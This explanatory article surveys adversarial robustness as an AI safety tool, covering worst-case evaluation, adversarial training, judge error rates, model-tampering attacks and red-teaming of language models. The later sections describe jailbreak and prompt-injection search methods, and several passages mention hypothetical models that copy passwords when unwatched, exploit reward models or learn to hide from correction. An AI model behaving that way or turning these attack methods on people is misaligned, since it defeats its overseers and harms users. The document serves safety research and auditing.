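# Adversarial robustness as a way to audit AI systems and train them for safety

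## Average-case and worst-case performance, and what each says about safety

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning system to keep behaving properly on inputs chosen to make it misbehave. The person, program or model that searches for such inputs is the adversary, and an input that succeeds is an adversarial input. Most academic work on the subject has dealt with image classifiers, which can mislabel a photograph after a change too small for a person to see. AI safety researchers use adversaries more broadly, to search for failures, meaning behaviour that must not happen even once. They use the failures found as evidence about whether the system is safe, which makes the search an audit, and as examples from which the system can learn to behave better, which is adversarial training.

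Both uses start from the same observation. A system can do very well on average and still do something terrible on a particular input.

### Two ways to score a model

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an input (a photograph, a question, the view from a car's cameras) and returns an output. During training, a program runs the model on many examples, scores each output with a loss (a number that grows as the output gets worse), and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. Some methods instead use a reward, which grows as the output gets better, and adjust the parameters to raise it. The examples come from an input distribution, which describes which inputs occur and how often, and is usually only implicit in the data.

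Write *f* for the model, *D* for the distribution and ℓ(*f*, *x*) for the loss on input *x*. Average-case performance is the expected loss over the distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\ell(f,x)]$$

Every input counts in proportion to how often *D* produces it. Worst-case performance is the largest loss anywhere in a stated set of inputs *S*:

$$\max_{x \in S}\ \ell(f,x)$$

A single bad input in the set *S* determines the worst-case score, however rarely it occurs. But someone has to specify what *S* contains, and the score can change completely if *S* changes.

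Ordinary training lowers the average, which developers can easily estimate by running the model on a few thousand fresh examples from *D*. Sampling doesn't give a comparable estimate of the maximum, because the input that produces it may never appear in the sample.

### What a good average leaves out

Suppose a service answers a billion requests a day and fails on one in a million. It succeeds 99.9999% of the time but still fails 1,000 times a day. If each request receives a reward between 0 and 1, those failures lower the average by at most one millionth, which is too little to notice on a benchmark. A test of 10,000 requests would miss them entirely about 99 times in 100. The average could be the same whether the failures were clumsy summaries or working recipes for a nerve agent, even though the recipes would be far more dangerous.

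*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that a focus on worst-case performance separates safety research from the rest of the field. If a system scores 99.9% on a benchmark, the 0.1% of cases it failed are more informative than the score, because a safety claim has to rule those failures out. The paper cites commercial aviation, where designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Navaie does not propose that number for AI, which lacks aviation's accident statistics, known failure modes, and consistent behavior from year to year. But the paper does apply the principle that standards of evidence should get stricter as the potential failure gets worse or harder to reverse.

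Navaie also checked what alignment researchers report, in a pilot of ten papers that one person coded. Four gave worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent check of its central claim. Those four were all the sample's papers on robustness, safety evaluation and red-teaming (testing by people or models that play the attacker), so the 40% figure mostly reflects how many papers of each kind were in the sample. None of the other six, which were on training from human feedback or on models' inner workings, reported a worst case. As a remedy, Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for safety research, one of which is that any major safety claim should have at least one independent, hostile replication. The code is meant to make claims checkable and does not certify any system as safe.

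The one-in-a-million figure also holds only if future requests resemble past ones. Google's flu predictor, which inferred outbreaks from search queries, is a mild example of what happens when they don't. CSET's *Why Robustness Is Key to Deploying AI* recounts that the model was accurate at first but by 2013 was overpredicting flu by a factor of two, apparently because people had changed how they searched, partly in response to Google's changes to its product. An adversary shifts the distribution on purpose. Someone who finds the one bad request in a million can send it repeatedly, making the failure rate 100% for that person's requests. General competence had not removed this weakness by 2023. That year, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, argued that worst-case robustness might continue to lag behind average-case capability.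 Its main evidence was that game-playing systems of the AlphaZero type were superhuman in ordinary play but still highly vulnerable to chosen attacks.

Good average-case performance is enough when no small number of decisions matters much. *Low-stakes alignment*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, calls such situations low-stakes. When the inputs change, the model does badly until its developers retrain it on the new data, but the damage in the meantime is small. Let *T* be the number of decisions, ρ the most that any single decision can change the value of the outcome, and *k* the number of decisions made before new data can influence the model. The goal is for the total shortfall, compared with a well-aligned model (one that does what people intend), to grow no faster than ρ*k*√*T*. The average shortfall per decision is then at most proportional to ρ*k*/√*T*, which approaches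 zero as *T* grows. Christiano can derive this bound only for convex losses, which are bowl-shaped, with no dips where training could get stuck above the minimum. Neural networks lack that property, so for them he relies on a heuristic argument.

The difficulty is that the bound depends on ρ. If one decision can destroy most of what is at stake, the bound allows for losing everything, with no chance to retrain afterwards. Christiano therefore splits alignment roughly into low-stakes alignment and handling catastrophes.

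Daniel Ziegler, who led the adversarial training team at the safety organisation Redwood Research, discussed the same distinction in an interview with Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. Ziegler considers two ways a model could score perfectly in training while pursuing a goal other than the intended one. It could behave well until a striking change in its inputs shows that it is in real use. Or it could misbehave at random, so rarely that the misbehaviour probably won't be caught in training but probably will occur in deployment, which is much larger.

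### Learning with catastrophes

In the essay *Learning with catastrophes* (2019, first posted in May 2016), Paul Christiano models the harder problem, worst-case performance. He defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian.

In the model, an agent acts over a sequence of episodes. Each episode produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of what the agent observed and did. (A model that labels photographs is the special case with one observation and one action.) A judge, which Christiano calls an oracle, can decide whether any transcript is catastrophic. During training, the developers can consult the judge freely and show it invented transcripts as well as real ones, so training can begin before the agent acts in the world.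 Once deployed, the agent must behave well without the judge, because people cannot review every action, such as each turn of a steering wheel, before it happens. Ziegler adds that a good judgement might take many runs of an AI system or many people, which would be impractical for every action.

A transcript should count as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible, meaning that we have a right to expect the agent to handle them. A car that speeds up when its camera clearly shows a pedestrian meets both conditions. If the camera feed was a pattern that no camera on any street could produce, the transcript fails the second condition.

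The two measures of success are then the probability of a catastrophic failure and the total reward assuming that none occurs. Keeping them separate means that good driving can't offset hitting a pedestrian. Christiano also relaxes the reward requirement. The agent only has to do as well as the best policy (a rule for choosing actions) that never makes a catastrophic decision, even if a policy that risks catastrophe would earn more.

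Taylor and colleagues (2016) had in mind guarantees of the form "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes." They cited a precedent in learning theory, the KWIK ("knows what it knows") framework, in which a learner must either answer accurately or report that it does not know, which it may do only a limited number of times.

### The idealised loop

With unlimited access to the judge, Christiano's problem has a simple solution. Before each episode, run the following procedure:

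1. Search over all possible environments, run the agent in each, and show the resulting transcripts to the judge.
2. If any transcript is catastrophic, add it to the training data with a reward of −1, which is lower than any ordinary episode can earn, and go back to step 1.

The real episode starts only when step 1 comes up empty.

The loop must stop if the agent is a competent learner and some catastrophe-free policy exists for it to learn. Suppose, for example, that the agent is choosing among 1,000 deterministic policies, at least one of which never causes a catastrophe, and that it drops any policy caught causing one. Each pass through step 2 eliminates at least one policy, so there can be at most 999 passes. Similarly, Christiano's general bound limits the number of passes to the time the agent needs to learn an optimal catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes.

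Step 1 makes the procedure impossible to run, because the number of environments grows exponentially with their length. A language model reads text in small chunks called tokens, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^94 possible prompts of only twenty tokens. Searching in a sensible order helps only to a limited extent, because later failures can be much harder to find than early ones. Christiano considers the case in which finding the *N*th failure takes 2^*N* seconds. The tenth then takes seventeen minutes and the thirtieth takes 34 years. Failures that the search misses can still occur once the system is in use, because the world runs far more trials than any training procedure. Some failures may be impossible to find by searching over inputs. Joe Carlsmith adds in *Giving AIs safe motivations* that developers cannot safely test the most dangerous behaviour directly,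 since that would mean giving the system a real chance to do it.

Christiano replaces the exhaustive search with an adversary, a second learner that plays the environment. The adversary and the agent take turns, producing a transcript. If the judge calls it catastrophic, the adversary gets +1 and the agent gets −1; if not, the adversary gets −1. The agent goes on to a real episode only after the adversary has failed in a fixed number of games. In later work, the contest is expressed as a single min-max objective, where the model minimises a loss that the adversary maximises. The hope is that if the adversary cannot produce a catastrophe, the world cannot either. Christiano did not think the method could work on its own, but he expected it to combine well with others.

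The same search audits the agent and supplies its training data. A transcript of a catastrophic failure shows that the agent is unsafe, and the agent is then trained on it. In the idealised loop, the last pass covers every environment, so finding no failures proves that the agent is safe, however it was trained. When an adversary covers only part of the space, finding no failures is weaker evidence. The agent may have stopped failing, or it may have learned to avoid only the failures that this adversary can find. Training the agent on the adversary's findings makes the second explanation more likely.

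### Never failing is less than always doing best

Christiano distinguishes benign failures from malign ones. In a benign failure, the system performs poorly because it doesn't know how to handle something unfamiliar. In a malign failure, it stays competent but pursues a goal nobody intended. A coding assistant fails benignly if it garbles a file in an obscure format, and malignly if it notices that nobody is watching and copies the passwords. Benign failures can still kill people when the stakes are high, as human incompetence can, but Christiano thinks it is neither necessary nor possible to eliminate them in the worst case. Malign failures seem less likely to him, and he thinks they may be avoidable even in the worst case.

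He admits that the line is blurry in places. For example, a system might predict what a person wants and then search all strategies for the one that scores highest on the prediction. A small error in the prediction is an ordinary mistake, but the search will find the strategies that exploit it, and the result can look a lot like malice.

The system must always behave acceptably, and Christiano defines "acceptable" by two conditions, which Evan Hubinger quotes in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. First, if a model always behaves acceptably and also earns a high reward on average, we can be happy with it. Second, requiring acceptable behaviour everywhere should not make a hard problem much harder. Honest mistakes are acceptable under this definition, and so is failing to do anything interesting. A medical chatbot that answers every question with "please ask a doctor" is always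 acceptable, even though it is never the best source of advice. The requirement of a high average reward rules that chatbot out. The definition suits chatbots better than cars, because doing nothing can be dangerous in a car moving at 65 miles per hour.

Training with a loss that heavily penalizes unacceptable outputs gives only a weak guarantee of safety, though Hubinger expects any safe system to include something of the kind. The guarantee holds on average, and only while the inputs in deployment follow the training distribution. A heavier penalty does not fix this, because the penalty is never applied if the model produces no unacceptable output on the training examples.

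### Whether any policy is safe everywhere

Christiano assumes in his model that some policies never produce a catastrophic transcript, no matter what nature does. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments under Christiano's essay that this is a strong assumption. If the environment can do anything a computer could simulate, and the judge looks only at outcomes, then for any outcome the judge would call catastrophic, some environment produces it regardless of what the agent does. For example, a meteor could hit a hospital however well the agent drives an ambulance. No policy would then pass the test, so the loop would never end.

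A commenter called rmoehn replied that the essay already has an answer. The judge sees actions as well as observations, and the first condition for a catastrophic transcript is a bad decision by the agent, so the ambulance example doesn't qualify. Shah accepted this reading but noted that if the judge condemns only decisions whose terrible results were foreseeable, the training aims at an agent that reliably tries to avoid foreseeable harm, which is a weaker goal than never letting a catastrophe happen. He wanted the essay to state that the judge must work this way, and rmoehn agreed.

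Shah seems to be right, and the smaller aim is also more sensible. As rmoehn pointed out, an agent answerable for every outcome would have reason to spend its effort guarding against meteors, and would neglect its actual work. Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-2019 Review* says that robustness to arbitrary mistakes is too much to ask, since humans do not meet that standard, and asks instead for an agent that is always trying to do what we want. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* limits the requirement to the dangerous inputs an AI is actually exposed to, which are far fewer than all possible inputs. These narrower standards make the worst case easier to meet, but they rely more on someone's judgement about which decisions were knowably bad and which inputs the system will really face.

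## Specifying the failure, the judge and the permitted inputs

A worst-case score depends on which inputs are permitted, what the adversary may know and do, and who decides whether a result is a failure. Security researchers call the first two together the threat model.

### Which inputs the adversary may use

In most research on image classifiers, the adversary starts from a photograph that the model labels correctly and may change every pixel a little. If *x*ᵢ is the brightness of pixel *i* on a scale from 0 to 255, the permitted set is

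$$S_\varepsilon(x) = \{\,x' : |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{for every pixel } i\,\}$$

and ε = 8 is a common choice. A computer can search this set efficiently, and nobody disputes the right answer, because a cat with faint noise over it is still a cat.

A model passes the test on a photograph of a picket fence if it labels the picture correctly however the adversary changes each pixel within the limit of eight brightness levels. If the adversary instead shifts the whole picture one pixel to the left, a person would see no difference, but pixels where a white slat met a dark gap change by perhaps 200 levels, 25 times the limit. The shifted picture is outside the tested set, so the model can fail on it without contradicting the earlier pass. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) cites earlier work in which small shifts and rotations fooled models that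 researchers had hardened against bounded pixel changes. Its own experiments, with 32 attacks of five types, showed that robustness to one type of change does not necessarily carry over to others.

Even a model that withstands several types of change can fail on an invisible change of another type, according to *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020). The paper instead permits any image close to the original, as measured by a neural network that approximates human perception. Training on that set more than doubled the next best method's accuracy against five types of attack not used in training.

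Real attackers rarely need their changes to be invisible. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector. Viewers will tolerate a cropped picture, so the pirate can make any change that keeps the fight watchable. The paper arranges such cases in five levels, starting with the most restrictive, where the attacker can make only changes that no person could detect. The next levels allow changes that preserve the content (the boxing match), then any input that would not arouse suspicion (a voicemail that triggers a voice assistant), then any input that carries a required payload (malware that still has to work), and finally any input at all.

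Christiano's definition of a catastrophe falls in the middle, permitting any plausible input. No formula describes that set, so people have to decide what belongs in it. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposed a contest in which a model had to label each picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. Attackers could submit any picture that human judges found to be unambiguously a bird or a bicycle, and the defence failed if the model made a single confident mistake.

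Tests of language models usually allow any input. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is because a harmful output should never occur, whatever the prompt, whereas an image classifier's answer of "cat" is wrong only for some pictures. This leaves no natural limit on the adversary, and therefore no common standard for comparing defences. It also means that a prompt asking the model to repeat a harmful text can count as a successful attack, even though it reveals no new weakness.

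### What the adversary may know and change

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) lists the methods this allows: fixed test sets, handwritten attacks, automated trial and error, and attacks borrowed from another model. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next token. White-box access adds the weights (the model's parameters) and the gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the loss. With gradients, the adversary can calculate which changes are likely to work instead of guessing. The paper treats access to documentation, training data and the developer's own test results as a separate category, called outside-the-box access.

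They also count fine-tuning, which is further training that alters the weights, as a white-box technique. This makes sense against a language model because, as Rando and colleagues note, the attacker wants harmful information out of the model and need not care whether fine-tuning damages it in other ways. It would be absurd against an image classifier, since the attacker could just train the classifier to perform badly.

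Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how much this extra power matters. They took a version of Llama 3, a language model whose weights anyone can download, and applied eight "unlearning" methods meant to remove hazardous knowledge of biology. They then attacked each resulting model with five kinds of adversarial prompt and six kinds of tampering, and scored it on multiple-choice questions, where random guessing scores about 0.25.

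| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| After representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| After tamper attack resistance | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

An auditor who could only write prompts would conclude that representation rerouting, the method with the best overall score, had removed the knowledge, but altering the model would recover about nine-tenths of it. Another method, tamper attack resistance, withstood alteration better, but the resulting model could barely hold a conversation, scoring 0.12 on a test where the original scored 0.78.

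Whether the 0.66 counts against a model depends on who will have the weights. Anyone can repeat the attack if the developer publishes them, but ordinary users can't if the model stays on a company's servers, where the company can also add filters. For this reason, *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) treats attacks on a model's internals mostly as a development tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit, partly because its results reflect how the system would behave in practice.

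Che and colleagues think that tampering is also informative about closed models. In their experiments, fine-tuning attacks were generally more successful than the best prompt attacks on the same model, so a model that withstands fine-tuning will probably withstand prompts that nobody has thought of yet. They compare this to designing a building for several times its expected load. Failure is weaker evidence, because a model that fails after fine-tuning may still be safe against every prompt. Few models withstand tampering. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested 21 open-weight models against nine tampering threats and found that current defences largely fail.

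The order in which the attacker and defender move also matters. Gilmer and colleagues point out that if attackers must commit to a method before seeing the defence, the method defines a distribution of inputs, and the defender can train on samples from it. This is an average-case problem again, but with a harder distribution. A worst-case test needs an adversary who moves last and can make an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence.

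### Who decides what counts as a failure

Harmful output is harder to identify than a mislabelled image because "harmful" has no formal definition. Rando and colleagues observe that even people struggle to judge whether bomb-making instructions would work. Researchers have to decide whether instructions that would not work still count as harmful, just as Redwood Research had to define an injury before training a model to avoid describing one. They also have to choose how much the judge sees, because an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, and a judge that reads one answer at a time may find nothing wrong.

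Because people are slow and expensive, auditors often use another language model as the judge. It can miss a real failure or raise a false alarm. Let θ be the true failure rate, *s* the share of real failures that the judge flags, and *f* the share of acceptable outputs that it flags by mistake. The measured rate is then, on average,

$$p = s\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta)$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use an equivalent formula for accuracy scores. Suppose that a model fails once in 1,000 outputs, and that the judge catches 90% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In 100,000 outputs, the expected counts are:

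| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable output | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The measured rate is 1.089%, almost eleven times the true rate, and only one flagged output in twelve is a real failure. If the developers fixed every failure, the measured rate would drop only to 1%.

Lee and colleagues correct for this by solving the formula for θ, which gives (*p* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*), with *s* and *f* estimated from a sample that people have labelled. In the example, the correction recovers the 0.1% failure rate if the estimate of *f* is exact. If the auditors instead estimate *f* at 0.9%, they get a failure rate of 0.21%, and if they estimate it at 1.1%, they get a negative rate. Estimating *f* to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 38,000 human labels on acceptable outputs. Having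 people read only the 1,089 flagged outputs would take far fewer labels and would find the 90 real failures among them, but it would miss the ten failures that the judge passed.

Misses are worse for an audit because they make a failing system look safe. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the known defect patterns and reported no defects at all on one dataset. The paper concludes that a reported rate of zero puts no bound on the true rate without independent human labels. Auditors also can't safely reuse a judge's error rates from another model, because this assumes that the judge behaves the same way on both, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) adds that correcting for a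 judge's errors goes wrong if those errors are concentrated in the riskiest material.

The more attempts an adversary makes, the more likely the judge is to mistake a harmless output for a successful attack. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 100 attempts on a perfectly safe model will produce at least one "success" 63% of the time, and 500 attempts will do so more than 99% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this effect in practice. It ran five attacks on four open-weight models and had people label 6,642 of the outputs that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. People rated 5,205 of them as harmless. Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, looked like the strongest on one model but was the weakest after correction for false alarms.

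Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced sample of these outputs. The sample was unusually hard because it contained only outputs that had already triggered one judge, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge would get right. But an adversarial search returns these hard cases. A panel of judges did not solve the problem, since on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Shared errors can also inflate a defence's score. Rando and colleagues warn that a defence that filters outputs with a model similar to the judge may score almost perfectly while missing exactly what the judge misses.

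### Does the worst case matter if nobody is attacking?

Gleave and colleagues at FAR.AI argue in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that accidents are not the only concern even when there is no outside attacker, so average-case testing is not enough. Most plans for aligning a powerful model use helper models to train or check it, and they think the main model can then act as an adversary to its helpers without anyone having intended it.

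The clearest case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's outputs, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the main model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model mistakenly gives its highest scores to a certain kind of confident nonsense, training will tend to find it, just as an attacker's search would, because both look for whatever raises the score. This can happen without the main model intending to deceive anyone. Reward models for language have given high scores to gibberish, which is one reason developers penalise the main model for straying too far from how it behaved before RLHF.

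More capable systems may still have this problem, as the earlier example of game-playing systems suggests. Gleave and colleagues' adversary beat a superhuman version of the Go program KataGo in 97% of games, though it was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. They consider robustness solved when nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, and they put the chance of this happening before transformative AI at 20%, after it at 45%, and never at 35%. They therefore favour alignment methods that still work when the helpers are exploitable.

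They rate RLHF as high-risk and auditing tools as low to medium, because training doesn't reward a model for fooling a tool that only checks it. Some pressure to fool the tool remains, because a lab whose expensive model fails a check will probably adjust the training and try again, which gives the model several chances to get past the same check.

One commenter on the essay argued that the reward model in RLHF only has to be right about the outputs that the main model produces now, or could reach with a little more training, rather than robust to everything. When training begins to exploit an error in the reward model, the bad outputs appear among those that people review, people rate them down, and the reward model learns from the correction. On this view, a fragile reward model just requires more human labels, and the commenter thought that larger models were needing fewer of them.

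One of the essay's authors replied that the number of corrections could be enormous if each fixes only one error, and that people might not be able to supply them fast enough once training aims at superhuman abilities. The author worried most that a period of wrong rewards could strengthen some part of the model that works against its developers, and that later corrections might teach that part to hide. The commenter expected exploited reward models to produce mostly useless output, which companies have a strong incentive to fix.

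The commenter seems to be right about ordinary chatbots. The argument covers only the inputs that a known amount of optimisation can reach, a much smaller set than "any input", and that is a reasonable threat model when developers can keep retraining. It holds only if people can recognise a bad output and the first bad output is not a disaster. The two sides are closer on the second condition than they look, because the commenter limited the argument to low-stakes alignment and supported adversarial training as a way to avoid high-stakes failures.

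### Safety and security

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define safety as avoiding unintended harm and security as resilience to intentional attack. They illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, reveals accidental corruption. It doesn't reveal deliberate changes, because an attacker can compute a new checksum to match the altered message. Detecting those changes requires an authentication code that depends on a secret key. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) describes the same gap in AI, where measures that reduce accidental harm are not robust enough against attackers.

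Safety and security failures can cause each other. A hijacked car may crash, and an attacker can exploit a bias that developers left in by accident. A misaligned model is hard to classify. Lin and colleagues class misaligned aims as a safety problem because no hostile person is involved, but a model that searches for weaknesses in its overseer calls for the kind of defence that security engineers build.

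One test can serve both purposes if the failure is the same and the tested inputs cover both accidents and attacks. If no prompt could make a chatbot produce a nerve-agent recipe, it wouldn't matter whether the user was a terrorist or a confused student. In practice, auditors rarely prove this. They find particular failures, which can matter for security but not much for accidents. A long string of gibberish that makes the chatbot produce the recipe is a serious security hole because an attacker can reuse it, but no student will type it by chance.

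Security tests can also omit cases that a safety audit needs. A team looking for prompts that extract forbidden recipes has little reason to test a routine, unmonitored overnight coding job, where a model with its own aims might copy passwords. Security and safety goals also occasionally conflict. A commenter on the FAR.AI essay suggested that people might trick a misaligned model into revealing that it had already broken into a server, which would be harder if developers had made the model resistant to tricks. A co-author agreed that this could provide an early warning, but expected it to work only for a short time because advanced systems would probably fix their own weaknesses.

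## Searching for failures

Once auditors have settled which inputs are permitted and who judges the results, they have to choose which inputs to try. When failures are rare, pass-or-fail results give them little guidance, because a thousand passes don't show which input came closest to causing a failure. Most adversaries therefore rely on a graded signal, which indicates that the model is getting closer to failing. Different adversaries get this signal from different sources, and each tends to miss the failures that its own signal doesn't lead it to.

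### Random testing

The simplest adversary samples inputs from the distribution that the developers expect until one causes a failure, with no signal to guide the search. This needs only black-box access and gives a direct estimate of the failure rate. But a failure that occurs once in 100,000 inputs takes 100,000 tests to find, on average.

Testers can try to do better by picking inputs that look difficult, but a system may also fail on inputs that look simple. *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* studied agents that navigate three-dimensional mazes about as well as people do on average. The researchers searched over maze layouts and found surprisingly simple mazes in which the agents failed to reach the goal. Random sampling almost never produces such a maze, according to Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) in *Identifying and eliminating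 bugs in learned predictive models*, and the agents kept failing even after the researchers removed many of the walls.

### Learning from an agent's weaker versions

A strong agent fails too rarely to teach an adversary where its weak points are. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, got round this by learning from weaker versions of the same agent. During training, an agent passes through many stages at which it still fails often, so the training run has already produced plenty of failures to learn from. The method works as follows:

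1. Collect episodes (complete runs in a simulator) from the weaker versions, with the starting conditions of each and whether it ended in failure.
2. Train a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions.
3. Draw many starting conditions from the ordinary distribution, score them all with the network, and run the finished agent on the one with the highest score. Repeat until the agent fails.

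Scoring a starting condition takes much less compute than running an episode. The predicted probabilities don't have to be accurate for the finished agent, as long as the network ranks dangerous starting conditions above safe ones.

The researchers tried this on a simulated car, which fails by crashing, and a simulated human body, which fails by falling over. The average number of episodes needed to find one failure was roughly:

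| Task | Random testing | Guided by the predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 200-fold |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,300-fold |

In some cases, random testing missed the failures even with as much computing power as the developers had used to train the agent. The guided search took minutes to hours instead of days. The paper also used the predictor to estimate how likely a failure is.

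The method depends on weak and strong agents failing in the same situations. That is plausible when the failure is a loss of balance, since a pose that topples a clumsy agent is probably also the hardest one for a good agent. It is much less plausible for failures that require competence. If a model only learns late in training to behave differently when nobody is watching, its earlier versions provide no examples of that behaviour, and the predictor will direct the search elsewhere. Always running the top-scored candidate can also turn up many variants of one failure and miss others.

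### Gradient search, and defences that only hide the gradient

An adversary attacking an image classifier can use the model's own gradients to guide its search. It changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, trims the result to stay within the permitted limit, and repeats. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recounts that simple programs of this kind break image defences far more reliably than people can. These programs also take little compute, but they need white-box access, and they fail when the gradient is uninformative, which a defence can cause without making the model any safer.

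Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave this problem a definition. Let *A*(*x*) be the altered version of input *x* that an attack *A* finds. The true and measured losses are then

$$L(f)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in S_\varepsilon(x)}\ell(f,x')\Big],\qquad \hat L(f,A)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\ell(f,A(x))\big]$$

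Since *A*(*x*) is in the permitted set, the measured loss cannot exceed the true loss. Uesato and colleagues call the difference, *L* − *L̂*, the model's obscurity to the attack. A low measured loss may mean that the model has few adversarial inputs, or that it has many and the attack is bad at finding them.

Uesato and colleagues attacked published defences again, using methods suited to each. One defence compresses every picture before classifying it, and the compression step has no usable gradient. Its designers had tested it with pictures made to fool an undefended model. Uesato and colleagues instead attacked the whole system with a method that doesn't need gradients. They nudged the picture in a random direction and then in the opposite direction, compared the two losses, and averaged many comparisons to estimate how to change the picture to fool the system.

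| Defence | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend (moves pictures back towards typical ones) | 75% | about 10% |
| High-level guided denoiser | 75% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 36% | about 1% |
| Compression | 15% | 0% |

The denoiser had won a competition against more than 100 attacks, none designed with knowledge of the defence. A single attack that computed the gradient through the denoiser and classifier together reduced accuracy to zero. Another defence, which flagged suspicious pictures, caught 99.7% of adversarial inputs at first but none once the attack also targeted the detector.

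The exception was an adversarially trained classifier, which kept 47% accuracy under gradient search and 51% under the gradient-free attack. The gradient-free attack beat gradient search on only 0.2% of pictures. This suggests that the 47% doesn't come mostly from failures being hard for gradient search to find, though a better attack could still lower it.

Gradients are much less useful against language models, because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount. Nasr and colleagues note that one standard method takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to optimise a string of only 20 tokens. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points out that the resulting string is also gibberish that no ordinary user would send.

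### People, trained attackers and language models

People don't need a numerical signal, because they can read a refusal and guess what caused it. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The task was prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a calendar entry, so that the agent obeys them instead of its user. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that an automated search also attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 attempts per scenario.

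This comparison favours people because it pools everyone who tried a scenario but gives the search only one run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. Much of the human advantage may come from having many people with different ideas, which also makes human testing expensive. Software can make each person faster. Redwood Research's software did this by suggesting which words to change.

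An attacker trained by reinforcement learning writes a prompt, receives a score based on the target's response, and adjusts its own parameters to score higher. It doesn't need access to the target's weights. In Nasr and colleagues' version, the attacker had five tries per session and 32 sessions per target. Against one defence it made almost no progress until it found a few prompts that partly worked, and then it improved rapidly. Such attackers tend to produce similar attacks. They also exploit flaws in the score. One learned to repeat a phrase many times because this made the target more likely to echo it, which raised the score but revealed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

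A language model can also search for failures without further training. Nasr and colleagues had one model revise earlier attempts while a second commented on them and rated each from 1 to 10. They added the ratings because a yes-or-no score would have made the process little better than random search. Successful searches typically took 13 to 110 attempts, depending on the target model and defence, and most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200. The search tried many languages, formats and disguises, but the researchers noticed no completely new strategy, so this kind of search mainly finds failures that known tricks can reach.

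*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single model with sixteen agents in eight teams. The agents post notes to a shared board and can look up the best attempts so far. An attempt earns partial credit when the target takes the planted action but gets some details wrong, so the agents can use near misses to work out what to refine. Similar agents can also run whole audits.

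Most trained attackers learn to cause one broad kind of failure, usually offensive or criminal content, because a classifier already exists to score it. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) wanted an attacker that could take any goal described in plain language, including goals not seen in training. They used a large language model to turn each goal description into specific examples, possible disguises and a marking scheme. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 36,000 prompts built from this material, with a reward of −0.2 for an unusable answer, 0 for a failed attack and 1 for a successful one.

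| Goals | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 33.9% | 85% |
| Not used in training | 20.9% | 29.4% |

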